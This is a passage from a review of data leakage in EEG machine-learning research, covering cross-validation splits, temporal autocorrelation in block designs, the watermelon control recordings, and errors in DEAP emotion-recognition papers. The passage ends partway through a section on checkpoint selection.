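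Del Pup and colleagues compared record-wise, subject-wise and nested testing on three tasks. One used the same 88-person dementia dataset, and another used 81 people with and without Parkinson's disease. In the third, 106 healthy people clenched their left or right fist or imagined doing so, which gave four labels. Across the three tasks, they trained more than 100,000 networks using four network designs. The scores are balanced accuracies, which count each label equally.

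Three of the four designs scored close to 100% on both disease tasks with record-wise splits. With subject-wise splits, the best scores were 85.4% for Parkinson's and 58.1% for the three dementia groups, both from the smallest design. Scores fell much less on the fist task, in which every subject had performed all four actions.

The researchers then measured how much validating on the test people adds to measured accuracy. These results are for the dementia task, tested on one person at a time, with the designs in order of complexity. Each figure is the median, across people, of the share of a person's segments that the network labelled correctly. The nested figures are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

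| Network design | Same person for validation and test | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | 88% | 63% |
| EEGNet | 94% | 60% |
| DeepConvNet | 91% | 52% |
| T-ResNet | 74% | 45% |

Both columns come from subject-wise splits, yet the nested scores are at least 25 points lower. The ranking changes too, with the simplest design moving from third place to first. The gap is probably so wide because each test person has only one diagnosis. Stopping training when the error for that person is lowest keeps whichever version of the network happened to favour that diagnosis. The bias was smaller when the researchers held out a tenth of the people at a time.

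In a preliminary check, Del Pup and colleagues also added another layer of held-out people and confirmed that both the record-wise and the ordinary subject-wise scores were too high.

### Why the choice of people still matters

Nested cross-validation removes this bias, but the results still vary widely. A test group with a tenth of 88 people has about nine, so misclassifying one more person lowers a network's accuracy by about 11 points. With subject-wise splits, scores for the best and worst test groups often differed by more than 30 points.

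Results also varied when the test person stayed the same. In the one-person version of nested cross-validation, any two networks tested on the same person had training sets that differed by only one person. In the disease tasks, the networks' accuracy on a single test person sometimes ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%.

A score near zero means the network consistently put the person in the wrong group, since random guessing would sometimes be right. Del Pup and colleagues suggest that the networks classify new people by their resemblance to people in the training data. If so, a patient whose EEG resembles a healthy participant's would get the wrong label for nearly every segment.

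Because of this variation, researchers can report an excellent score even when they keep each person's data in only one group. When Del Pup and colleagues picked the most favourable validation person for each test person, DeepConvNet's median accuracy on the dementia task was 99%, compared with 52% when they used all the validation people. A good result from a single division into training, validation and test groups may therefore be luck. Del Pup and colleagues recommend the ten-by-ten procedure for datasets of more than 50 people, and testing on one person at a time for smaller ones.

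### How well EEG can detect Alzheimer's

Simpler models have done better on the 88-person dataset than these networks. In *Leakage-Safe Empirical Benchmarking of EEG-Based Machine Learning Pipelines for Dementia Classification*, a different group (Wang, Madarasingha and colleagues, 2026) calculated 1,596 features from each segment and chose the best 100 using only the training participants' data. They trained a support vector machine on those features and averaged its output over each person's segments to reach one diagnosis per person. With each person held out in turn, it distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 87.7% accuracy (57 out of 65). Its accuracy in classifying all three groups was 70.5%.

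EEG therefore seems to contain a sign of Alzheimer's disease. The 87.7% figure is probably somewhat high, because the team appears to have compared several methods on the same people and picked the best one. With only 65 people, the margin of error is about eight points either way.

*The AHEPA EEG benchmark* (Miltiadous, Ntetska et al., 2026) reviewed 46 journal articles that used this dataset and sorted them into three tiers by how rigorously they tested their models. Requirements for the top tier included keeping each person's data entirely in either the training set or the test set, using only the training data for selection and tuning, and repeating the test with several different splits of the people. Average accuracy at telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people was 82% in the top tier, 89% in the middle tier and 97% in the lowest, which contained 22 of the 46 studies.

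The sorting is not fully consistent, because the middle tier includes a study that the review itself describes as splitting the data by segment. The reviewers also created the dataset and placed a study of their own in the top tier. Neither point is likely to explain a 15-point gap.

### Guidelines and current practice

Recent recommendations for testing these models are largely consistent. Li and colleagues say that only testing on people absent from the training data validly measures how useful a model is for new patients. Razmara, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Best Practices in EEG Analysis*, advise splitting data by subject, session or block of recording, depending on the purpose, and choosing features using only the training portion of each split. Racz and Csukly also recommend nested cross-validation, testing on independent datasets and sharing code, and provide a checklist for reporting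 how a study handled each step.

It is harder to say whether researchers have changed their methods. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of studies at high risk of leakage fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. But only three of its 44 studies date from the earlier period, so the 66.7% is two papers out of three. Most of the 44 used brain scans, and only four used EEG.

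EEG studies seem to have become less likely to put the same person's data in both the training and test sets. Brookshire and colleagues found that 39 of 63 studies used record-wise splits, which allow this overlap. Miltiadous and colleagues reviewed 46 articles from 2023 to 2025, and 11 failed the criterion for keeping each person's data in only one set. The review's descriptions suggest that at least two more should have failed. The reviews used different rules and covered different conditions, so the true improvement may be smaller than these counts imply. Many of the newer papers had other faults, such as using everyone's data to choose features or settings, or relying on a single split.

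In schizophrenia research, Racz and Csukly found errors of one kind or the other in about 65% of 95 papers. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% in papers where they found leakage and 86% in papers where they found none. The problem persists with newer technology. When they tested a foundation model pretrained on a very large collection of EEG, record-wise splits raised its accuracy by an average of 22.5 percentage points across three datasets.

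Tests on independent data are still rare. Only seven of the 44 studies that Young and colleagues reviewed included one, and none of the 95 schizophrenia papers reported how a model trained on one dataset performed on another.

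## Reading images and emotions from EEG: recordings made close together in time

Splitting data by person stops a model from recognising people, but it isn't always the right test. Many EEG studies train and test on the same people to detect something that changes from minute to minute, such as what a person is looking at or how hard they are concentrating. These studies are prone to temporal leakage, in which a model can infer a recording's label from when it was made.

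The leak arises because EEG signals recorded close together in time resemble each other, which is known as temporal autocorrelation. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes. Electrodes shift slightly, nervous participants relax, others grow drowsy, and people with tired eyes squint, which adds electrical activity from the facial muscles. These changes overlap, so each part of a session has its own combination.

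Making recordings close together in time does little harm if the conditions alternate quickly, because each condition is then spread across the whole session. But researchers often record in blocks, keeping a participant in one condition for a while before moving to the next. Every record from the same block has the same label. A random split puts neighbouring records in both the training and test data, so a model can predict the label correctly by identifying the block.

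### Forty kinds of object in forty blocks

In 2017, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at from about half a second of EEG. Its accuracy was 82.9%, compared with a chance level of 2.5%. Earlier work they cited had reached 29% with far fewer kinds of object.

Six people each looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 of each kind of object, for half a second per photograph. All 50 photographs of one kind appeared in a single 25-second block, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. The researchers used about 80% of the EEG segments for training and 10% for testing. Each test segment therefore came from the same 25-second block as roughly 40 training segments with the same label.

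Li, Johansen and colleagues (2021), in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, repeated the experiment at Purdue University with six new people. They showed each person the same photographs both in blocks and in random order, and repeated the block version with five of the six. They could reproduce the high scores when the photographs were shown in blocks, but every method they tried fell to chance level when the order was random.

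That result could mean either that the blocks had supplied the information all along or that the mixed order had made the brain's responses harder to read. To find out, Li and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the mixed recordings with block numbers. Every segment in the first block now had label 1, even though the photographs in it showed many different objects. Accuracy rose from chance to nearly 100% with some methods, so a model could identify the block without any information from the pictures.

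They also trained models on one run of the block experiment and tested them on another run from the same person. When the objects appeared in the same order in both runs, accuracy dropped steeply but often stayed above chance, which suggests that the models were partly using the time since the start of the recording. When the order changed, accuracy fell to about chance, though only one person did a run in a different order.

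Two more tests used Spampinato's own data. In the first, accuracy fell to chance when the models were trained on five people and tested on the sixth. In the second, the Purdue group filtered out the slowest changes in the signal, and the original network's accuracy dropped from about 93% in their rerun to about 32%. Some methods even did well with a single millisecond of signal, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen, although the brain's response to a picture takes far longer than that.

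Li and colleagues conclude that a block experiment is contaminated if test records come from the same block as training records, or from close in time to training records of the same class. It is also contaminated if the classes appeared in the same order in the training and test recordings. They looked for these faults in 122 papers that classified EEG. About a third seemed free of them, about a third seemed affected, and the rest gave too little detail to judge. In about a dozen papers, researchers had introduced the problem by reusing data from block experiments whose original designers had taken care to avoid it.

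### The reply from the original team

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, replied to the critique before it appeared in print. They accepted that slow drift had inflated the 82.9% accuracy, because they had inadvertently used unfiltered data. After filtering, the original network scored at most 22%, but their newer network reached 48.8%, far above the 2.5% expected by chance. They argued that timing contributed very little to the newer network's result.

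Their most direct evidence came from the blank screens between blocks. They reasoned that a network relying on timing should label the EEG from a blank screen as the kind of object shown just before or just after it. Two of the 40 possible labels counted as correct, so chance was 5%. Four networks, each tested on two frequency ranges, scored between 3.8% and 9.1%.

Palazzo and colleagues also blamed the Purdue results on the length of the recordings. Spampinato's participants rested after every ten blocks, or about four minutes of pictures, whereas the Purdue sessions lasted more than 23 minutes with no reported breaks. Bored participants stop attending to the pictures, which would leave mostly drift in the signal. To support this, they compared how far above chance one type of network scored on data where only timing could help it. The margin was 4.4 points for sessions of about four minutes,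 17.1 for 11 minutes, 50.3 for 23 minutes and 61.9 for 28 minutes.

The argument about length is plausible and is a good reason to keep sessions short. But those four figures are weak evidence for it, because the shortest sessions used a different test and the two longest came from the other laboratory. The 17.1 points are also hard to call negligible. They come from the original team's mixed-order recordings with block numbers as labels, where the network scored 19.6%, compared with 33.5% on the real block experiment.

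The blank-screen test is also less decisive than it seems. Six of the eight scores were above 5%, and a blank screen changes the EEG, so a network that had learned to recognise blocks from people looking at pictures might fail to recognise the same few minutes when the screen was blank.

The bigger problem is that the original team also could not read the pictures from mixed-order recordings. Their networks scored 2.1% to 3.0%, in sessions half as long as the Purdue ones. They attribute the low scores to the mixed order, since the response to one picture may still be under way when the next appears, and people notice the category more easily after seeing many examples in a row. This may be true, but it does not explain why accuracy collapses when the pictures are still in blocks and only the train-test split changes.

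In *Confounds in the Data* (2022), a follow-up from the Purdue group, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues tested this with the newer network. On Spampinato's data, the network scored 65.0% with the original split and 2.6% on people it had not seen. On the Purdue data, the group filtered the signal, trained models on one block run and tested them on another with the same order of pictures. None of the eight methods exceeded 5.3% for any of the five people. Those participants had seen the pictures in blocks, so the mixed order can't explain the low scores, although the long sessions still could.

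Overall, the evidence favours the critics, but it does not rule out that EEG contains some information about what people see. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2021), in *Object Classification from Randomized EEG Trials*, collected much more data in mixed order and scored above chance, but only marginally.

### EEG from ten watermelons

When a person looks at pictures, an EEG recording contains both the brain's responses and drift in the signal. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by using watermelons. The researchers fitted 64-electrode caps to ten watermelons and recorded each for over an hour. These recordings contained drift and electrical noise but no brain activity.

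They then cut up the recordings and labelled them as if they came from three well-known human experiments:

- **Images.** Following Spampinato's design, they marked out 40 blocks of 25 seconds, each with its own object label, and cut each block into half-second segments.
- **Emotions.** They marked out 40 one-minute stretches, as if the watermelon had watched 40 film clips, gave each stretch one of four emotion labels, and cut it into two-second segments.
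- **Attention.** They marked out eight six-minute stretches, labelled each according to whether the listener was supposedly attending to a speaker on the left or the right, and cut it into one-second segments.

For comparison, they did the same with EEG from ten people who had listened to stories. Those recordings contained brain activity, but it had nothing to do with the labels. A simple convolutional network produced these accuracies:

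| Design | Chance level | Watermelons, random split | Watermelons, whole stretches held out | People, random split | People, whole stretches held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.5% | 88.8% | – | 69.8% | – |
| Emotions | 25% | 88.7% | 24.7% | 74.4% | 25.3% |
| Attention | 50% | 82.7% | 50.0% | 93.3% | 59.3% |

Xu and colleagues' network identified the pictures paired with watermelon recordings more accurately than Spampinato's network had identified pictures from human recordings. When they connected their network to an image generator, it produced recognisable versions of the paired pictures far more often than expected by chance. Two cells for the image design are empty because each object has only one block. Holding out that block removes the object from the training data, so no within-person split can fix the design.

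### Which stretch, and which label

The paper explains these scores by splitting the network's prediction into two steps. Let x be a segment of EEG, y its label, and z the stretch of recording it came from. The probability of a label given the segment is then a sum over all the stretches:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) × p(z | x)

The term p(z | x) is the network's guess at which stretch the segment came from. The other term, p(y | x, z), is the probability of the label once the stretch is known. It can depend on the segment as well, because a real brain response would provide further evidence about the label. (The paper writes an integral, which becomes a sum when there is a fixed number of stretches.)

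In a watermelon there is no brain response, so the segment provides no further evidence and the formula becomes:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z) × p(z | x)

Here p(y | z) is only a lookup table that gives each stretch's label. Suppose stretch 17 is labeled "happy" and stretch 18 is labeled "sad". If the network gives a segment a 90% chance of coming from stretch 17 and a 10% chance of coming from stretch 18, it will predict "happy" with 90% confidence, even though it has learned nothing about happiness.

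Xu and colleagues measured both steps in the emotion design. The network matched 97.0% of the watermelon EEG segments to the correct one of 40 stretches. A second, very small network then used what the first had learned about the stretches to assign emotion labels with 92.8% accuracy.

Holding out whole stretches breaks the second step. If stretch 17 is missing from the training data, the lookup table has no entry for it. The network can still match it to the stretches it most resembles, but their labels are unrelated to the correct one, so accuracy falls to 25%. Identity confounding works the same way, except that z is the person.

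The formula also shows why a high score from a human study is hard to interpret. With a random split, a model can score higher both by picking up real brain responses and by recognizing which stretch of the recording a sample came from, and the score alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

Another result from Xu's team bears on the dispute over Spampinato's data. The team withheld six randomly chosen blocks of the image design during training, so the network could only assign their segments to the other 34. It assigned 79% of the watermelon segments and 78% of the human ones to a block next to the true one in time. Palazzo and colleagues had looked for this behaviour in the blank-screen data and hardly found it, but they had filtered their data and Xu's team had not.

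The second result shows that this filtering can't rule out timing as the source of Palazzo and colleagues' 48.8%. They obtained that figure from activity between 55 and 95 cycles per second, and argued that such rapid signals are unlikely to carry slow changes. But although each cycle is short, the strength of the activity can stay steady for minutes. Using only that frequency range, Xu's network still identified the blocks with 42.2% accuracy in watermelons and 61.6% in people. The equipment and networks differed, so this doesn't prove that timing produced the 48.8%.

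When Xu and colleagues trained on some watermelons and tested on others, accuracy was at chance, as it should be. They point out that with human data, a network can still learn to recognise stretches of recording during training, because that is the easiest way to fit the training data, and may then fail to learn a weaker but genuine signal. Chance accuracy on new people therefore doesn't prove that there is no signal. They also stress that many EEG studies of images, emotion, sleep and attention do not depend on this shortcut.

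Holding out whole stretches of a recording still leaves a problem if the same pictures appear in training and testing, because a model can learn the individual pictures. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) estimates that this inflated published accuracies by 4% to 7%.

The fault persists in recent data. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines a dataset in which participants wrote all the examples of one letter before moving on to another. The model mostly confused letters that are next to each other in the alphabet, such as f and g, and not just letters with similar shapes. If participants wrote the letters in alphabetical order, the recordings of neighbouring letters were also made close together in time.

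### Which speaker a person is listening to

Researchers hope that hearing aids will one day use EEG to detect which voice the wearer wants to hear and amplify it. In a typical experiment, several people speak at once from different directions and the participant attends to one of them for a minute or more. Researchers already knew that cutting up such a trial and splitting the pieces at random between training and test sets inflates accuracy, and many now hold out whole trials for testing.

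*Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this may not be enough. In two earlier datasets, participants listened to 40 trials with four possible directions, and the direction changed only after every ten trials. The team recorded 16 new people with the same speech materials but shuffled the trials, so the direction could change each time. For both the earlier and the new data, they trained and tested decoders on different trials from the same people.

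With one second of scalp EEG, the better of the two networks identified the direction with 92.3% accuracy in the block recordings and 29.1% in the shuffled recordings. Guessing gives 25%. The ten trials in a block were close enough in time for the network to recognise the block from trials it had trained on.

The team then relabelled the shuffled recordings by order of playback, so that trials 1 to 10 had one label, trials 11 to 20 another, and so on. These labels were unrelated to where the participant was listening, but the networks predicted them with up to 65% accuracy.

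An older and simpler method did about equally well in both designs. It uses the EEG to reconstruct how the loudness of the attended speech rose and fell, compares the reconstruction with each of the four voices, and picks the closest match. Slow drift helps this method little, because the method has to follow moment-to-moment changes in the speech. Its accuracy was well above the 25% expected by chance even with shuffled trials, so the new participants' EEG did contain information about whom they were listening to.

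Leakage may not explain all of the drop from 92.3%. The block and shuffled recordings came from different people, and brain responses were more consistent from trial to trial in the block recordings, a benefit Palazzo and colleagues had argued for. But a modest gain in consistency could hardly account for 63 points, especially when the networks could detect the playback order so well.

### How hard a person is working

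Estimating mental workload is closer to what a study of AI assistants might attempt. Schroeder and colleagues analysed three datasets in which a total of 74 people did the n-back task. Participants watch a series of digits or letters and respond when the current one matches the one shown n steps earlier, so a larger n means more to remember. The models had to distinguish an easier level from a harder one using two seconds of EEG, and chance accuracy was 50%.

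The researchers tested four types of model in four ways. The strictest test imitated real use by training on the first set of recordings and testing on the later ones. Another held out one set at a time, regardless of order. The remaining two ignored the sets and divided the data into ten parts, either as consecutive pieces or after shuffling. These are the average accuracies for the simplest and the most heavily tuned model:

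| Test | Simplest model | Most heavily tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the first set, test on later ones | 59.4% | 65.9% |
| Hold out one set at a time | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Ten consecutive pieces | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Ten shuffled parts | 66.0% | 85.2% |

Shuffling raised the tuned model's average by about 19 points and the simple model's average by about 7. The paper's headline figure of 30.4 points is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the tuned model. The amount of training data explains little of this, because doubling it while still holding out whole sets added only two to four points.

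The two-second segments did not overlap, so near-duplicates did not cause the inflated results. Splitting the data into consecutive pieces inflated results almost as much as shuffling, because most pieces began or ended in the middle of a set, leaving the rest of that set in the training data.

The choice of test also changed which model looked best. The tuned model clearly beat the other three in the shuffled test, but in the strictest test it was no better than two of them at separating the easiest level from the hardest, and worse than one of them at separating the two hardest.

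Even holding out whole blocks can fail to prevent leakage, as one of the datasets shows. Each day, its participants did three runs in a row at one difficulty level before moving to another. Schroeder and colleagues got accuracy about ten points higher on average when they split the first day's data by run than when they split three days' data by day. In the split by run, the held-out run had been recorded close in time to two training runs of the same difficulty and far from the runs at other levels.

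Readers often can't tell whether a published result has this problem. Schroeder and colleagues cite a review of workload studies in which 93% named their cross-validation method but only 25% gave specific details of how they split the data.

### One block with an assistant and one without

Suppose that 30 people wear EEG caps while they write reports, for 20 minutes with an AI assistant and then for 20 minutes without it. A model trained on short segments of the recordings tells the two conditions apart with 95% accuracy, and the researchers conclude that the assistant changes people's mental state. If they split the segments at random into training and test sets, the result doesn't support that conclusion. Segments recorded close together in time resemble each other, so a model could reach the same accuracy even if the recordings came from watermelons.

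A subject-wise split would not be enough to fix this study, because everyone used the assistant first. A model could learn what people's EEG looks like early and late in a session, for example from growing drowsiness, and apply that to someone new. A fixed order can also bias the results of a study that uses no model. If people relax as they get used to the laboratory, the second condition will appear calming, whichever it is.

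Having half the participants start without the assistant fixes this problem. Across the group, time in the session is then unrelated to the condition, and a model that detects only whether a recording came early or late should score about 50% on new people. Varying the order between people is not enough when a model is trained and tested on the same person. Each person then needs several blocks with the assistant and several without, in a varied order, with whole blocks held out for testing. Schroeder and colleagues recommend many short blocks over a few long ones.

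Short blocks suit only effects that fade quickly, such as a change in concentration, because anything a person learns from the assistant in one block carries over into the next. For lasting effects, researchers can give each person only one condition and compare groups. Each participant then has a single label throughout, as in a diagnostic study, so the split must be subject-wise, with all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set.

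Researchers can also measure how much timing contributes by recording some participants for two blocks without the assistant, labeling one block "with assistant" anyway, and running the entire analysis on those recordings. Any accuracy above 50% comes from something other than the assistant. Even if the model scores about 50% on this check, its accuracy in the real comparison might come from people typing less when an assistant drafts the text. The tasks therefore need to involve similar movements before anyone can interpret the result as a change in mental effort.

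## Emotion recognition on the DEAP dataset: errors found in 88 of 101 papers

Studies of emotion can't switch conditions every few seconds, because a feeling takes time to build up. Researchers usually show people a film clip or music video lasting a minute or more, ask how it made them feel, and cut the recording into short segments. As the watermelon recordings showed, a model trained on some segments of a recording can label the rest by recognising the stretch they came from. Many teams have tested emotion models on the same public recordings, so it is possible to check how often they trained and tested on segments of the same recording, and how much this raised their scores.

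### Thirty-two people and forty music videos

Koelstra, Mühl and colleagues (2012) created DEAP, one of the most popular of these datasets. They recorded EEG from 32 people while each watched 40 one-minute excerpts from music videos. To find videos that would evoke different emotions, they used software that picks out a video's highlights, an online rating tool, and mood tags from the music website last.fm.

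After each video, the participants rated their reaction from 1 to 9 on several scales. The main ones are valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was), arousal (how calm or excited they felt) and dominance (how much in control they felt). A model usually has to predict whether a rating was above 5. The labels therefore come from each person's own ratings, whereas some other emotion datasets assign the same label to everyone who watches a given film.

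Each person supplies 40 labelled trials, one per video, but splitting them into one-second segments produces 2,400 records. Every segment gets the rating for the whole video, which assumes that the feeling lasted the full minute. *EEG based Emotion Recognition* (2022), a tutorial, warns that many labels will be wrong if it didn't.

*Sneaky emotions* (Moreno-Alcayde, Traver and Leiva, 2023) lists 13 accuracies for valence on DEAP from papers published between 2019 and 2023. They range from 67% to 99%, with no clear trend over the years. In the paper's own test data, about 55% of the segments had a positive label, so a model that always predicts "positive" would score about 55%.

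### How many papers had errors

Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, looked for four errors in papers that used DEAP. They searched for English-language journal articles from 2017 to 2023 and found 385. From those whose full text they could get, they chose the most cited in each year. They then removed papers that combined EEG with other signals, which left 101. Their counts therefore describe highly cited papers, which may differ from the rest.

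| Error | Papers with the error | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of one trial in both training and test data | 58 | 4 |
| Model settings tuned using test data | 33 | 13 |
| Features or model chosen by test score | 31 | – |
| Features reduced using all the data | 27 | 8 |

In total, 88 papers had at least one error: 42 had one, 33 had two, 11 had three and two had all four.

The last row of the table looks better than it should because 64 of the papers didn't do any feature reduction (keeping the most useful features or combining many into a few). Of the 37 that did, 27 used all the data for it, eight were unclear, and only two clearly used the training data alone.

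Khan and colleagues inferred most of these errors from the papers' wording. If a paper described cutting trials into segments and then running ordinary cross-validation on the segments, they counted that as an error. Two of them assessed each paper independently, and the whole group settled disagreements. They also checked the code for the few papers that supplied it.

Because Khan and colleagues judged papers by their wording, they may have faulted researchers who used a correct procedure but described it badly. They may also have missed leakage that the text didn't reveal, and counted those papers as valid.

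The 31 papers in the third row are probably the hardest to judge. Comparing several models on the test data is normal, and it becomes an error only when researchers present the best model's score as an estimate of how well it would do on new data. In papers that reported several versions, the best and worst test accuracies differed by 0.24 to 49.7 points. Those gaps don't measure inflation, because some versions really are better than others.

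Khan and colleagues blame peer review, because they found the errors using only what the journals' reviewers could have read. This criticism is fair for segmentation errors, which both the 2022 tutorial and *LGGNet* (2021) explain. *LGGNet* introduced a neural network and tested it on DEAP with whole trials held out. Improper tuning is harder for reviewers to spot, because many papers describe their tuning in too little detail.

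They also suspect researchers of leaving stronger rivals out of their comparison tables. Of 21 papers that did the same kind of prediction and included such a table, only four listed an earlier result better than their own. Thirteen of the 21 left out at least three better models that were already in print when the paper was submitted. With errors in 58 papers, legitimate reasons can hardly be the usual explanation for these omissions. Some may still have been legitimate, because a team that holds out whole trials has good reason not to compare its 60% with another team's 95% from a random split.

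### Cutting one trial into sixty segments

Khan and colleagues deliberately made the errors to see how much they matter. In their first experiment, they predicted valence separately for each person in DEAP, using the strength of the EEG in five frequency bands. Their nearest-neighbours model gave each test segment the most common label among the five most similar training segments.

With uncut trials, five-fold cross-validation gave an accuracy of about 53%. Accuracy rose to over 90% when each trial was cut into six segments and the segments were divided at random between training and test sets. With 60 segments per trial, it was nearly 100%. When one whole trial was held out at a time, accuracy stayed near 52% however finely the recordings were cut.

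The steep rise fits how the model works. With six segments per trial, the training data contains about four of the other five segments from a test segment's video, and three matching neighbours are enough for a majority. With 60 segments per trial, it contains about 47 of the other 59.

Khan and colleagues then repeated the experiment on an hour of recordings from a watermelon, which they divided into 40 one-minute trials with random labels. Under the random split, accuracy again rose with the number of segments, although there was no emotion to detect.

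The inflation is sometimes smaller. White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, also cut DEAP trials into 60 segments, but their random splits gave accuracies of only 65% to 72%. They kept 30 of 160 features, which may have removed some of the detail that identifies a trial.

White and Power compared the ten videos each person rated most pleasant with the ten they rated least pleasant and ten from the middle. They also shuffled the labels between trials, so that all segments of a trial kept a common label that had nothing to do with emotion. These are their results for nearest neighbours, where guessing gives 50%:

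| Videos compared | Random split, real labels | Random split, shuffled labels | Whole trials held out, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and neutral | 70.8% | 65.1% | 58.9% |
| Unpleasant and neutral | 67.5% | 64.3% | 54.0% |
| Pleasant and unpleasant | 72.0% | 63.8% | 62.3% |

A model could therefore achieve most of the random-split accuracy without any emotional signal. When White and Power shuffled the labels segment by segment, which also removed the link between trial and label, accuracy fell to 50%.

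The right-hand column suggests that DEAP contains some information about emotion. With whole trials held out, the model distinguished pleasant from unpleasant videos 62.3% of the time, compared with about 49% when the labels were shuffled. This task is easier than the usual one because it leaves out videos with middling ratings.

### Whether holding out whole trials is too strict

If random splits give scores that are too high, scores from whole-trial splits could still be too low. White and Power tested this with an experiment of their own. Participants read, listened or rested in trials of different lengths, and the researchers compared both kinds of split with a reference accuracy that they treated as the truth. Reading was easy to tell from resting, and listening was hard. Each task had six minutes of data at each trial length, cut into five-second segments. These are the averages for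 a support vector machine:

| Tasks and trial length | Reference | Random split | Whole trials held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening or resting, 15 seconds | 64.4% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| Listening or resting, 60 seconds | 64.4% | 74.6% | 57.4% |
| Reading or resting, 15 seconds | 93.2% | 91.9% | 90.7% |
| Reading or resting, 60 seconds | 93.2% | 92.5% | 89.0% |

In *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, with long trials and a weak signal, the random split overestimated accuracy by about ten points and the whole-trial split underestimated it by seven. The largest individual errors were about 15 and 11 points, respectively. With short trials, both methods came within about three points of the reference.

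The underestimate probably arises because six minutes of one-minute trials is only six trials per task, and holding some out leaves the model very few separate trials to learn from. This should matter less in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the model trained on 39 of the 40 videos each time, so the true accuracy behind their 52% is unlikely to be high.

White and Power recommend taking fewer segments from each trial and reporting both scores. Reporting both gives readers a rough range, but the random-split score shouldn't be reported alone. Shorter trials would help more, but a video has to be long enough to produce a feeling.

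### Moving a little of the test data into training

Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues varied the amount of data leakage while training one convolutional network to predict valence on DEAP. They changed only how they divided the data. In the first test, they held out a fifth of the people at a time and used most of their segments as a fixed test set. They then moved a growing share of those people's remaining segments into the training data.

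With no segments from the test participants in training, accuracy was about 50%. The researchers set aside 16% of the dataset for testing, which left another 4% from the same participants that could be moved into training. When they moved 80% of these spare segments, accuracy reached 75%. This added only 3.2% of the dataset to the 80% already in training, far too little extra data to explain a 25-point rise by itself. When they set aside fewer segments for testing, and so had more to move, accuracy reached 86%.

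In another test, the network trained on earlier parts of each video and then labeled the last 12 seconds. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 88%, depending on how much of the video it had trained on and how short the segments were. Across all the tests, the same network on the same dataset scored from chance to nearly 90%, most of the range in the published results. One team that Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues cite reported 87% with ten-fold cross-validation and 69% when it held out one person at a time, though with slightly different networks.

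Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues conclude that emotions essentially cannot yet be read from a new person's EEG without calibration, and that a short calibration session might help. Neither conclusion follows from their results. One network's score of 50% does not show that other networks can't do better, and they cite other teams that reported 69% to 80% on people who were not in the training data.

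The case for calibration is weak because the segments they moved into training appear to have come from the same videos as the test segments, whereas a real calibration session would use different videos. In another of their tests, which was closer to real calibration, the network had trained on the same people watching other videos, and its accuracy was again as low as 50%. It rose to 73% only when the training data included segments from the test videos.

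### Choosing features and settings

Holding out whole trials does not prevent the other errors that Khan and colleagues found in their review. They tested these errors in two further experiments, this time keeping each one-minute trial whole and using 70% of a person's trials for training and 30% for testing.

First, they ranked the features by how well each separated high ratings from low ones, and gave the best to a nearest-neighbour model. They used all 40 trials for the ranking in the flawed version, and only the training trials in the correct version. Next, they tuned the model's settings, such as the number of neighbours and how it measures similarity. In the flawed version, they kept the settings that scored best on the test trials, and in the correct version, they chose them by cross-validation within the training trials.

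| Prediction | Features ranked on all data | Features ranked on training data | Settings tuned on test data | Settings tuned on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 77.4% | 62.2% | 84.4% | 62.5% |
| Arousal | 76.8% | 62.5% | 82.3% | 60.7% |
| Dominance | 77.2% | 61.2% | 83.0% | 61.6% |
| Watermelon, random labels | 64.0% | 47.0% | 77.7% | 50.5% |

Ranking features on all the data added about 15 points on DEAP, and tuning on test data added about 22. On the watermelon data, the same two errors added 17 and 27 points.

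Tuning does more damage even though the model never trains on the test trials, probably because there are so few of them. Each person has only 12 test trials (30% of 40), so one lucky guess raises their score by more than eight percentage points. If ten models guess at random and independently on the same 12 trials, each has an expected accuracy of 50%, but the expected accuracy of the best one is about 72%. The settings compared in real tuning give more similar predictions than ten independent guessers, but there can also be many more than ten combinations to try.

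Even the correct accuracies of 61% to 63% overstate what the model learned, because high and low ratings were not equally common. With correctly ranked features, Khan and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 59% for valence and 54% for arousal and dominance. A simple model like theirs doesn't establish how well emotions can be predicted from EEG, but these results are far below the accuracies of 85% or more that many papers report.

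The flawed versions would also have supported a wrong conclusion about the watermelon, because 78% accuracy would be considered respectable in this field. Khan and colleagues did not test all the errors together, but they warn that several at once could inflate accuracy further. Of the 101 papers, 46 had more than one error.

The remedy is again to make every choice using only the training data. *LGGNet* did this with nested cross-validation on each person's DEAP trials. Some researchers also create artificial training examples by slightly altering real ones. Razmara and colleagues point out that these must be made only from the training data, because an altered copy of a test record would reveal that record's label.

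### Choosing among saved versions of a network

With neural networks, researchers must also choose which saved version, or checkpoint, to evaluate. Picking the checkpoint with the best test score inflates that score, as Del Pup and colleagues found with dementia. In emotion recognition, Lei and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of this error from that of the segmentation error by comparing four conditions: neither error, each error alone, and both together.

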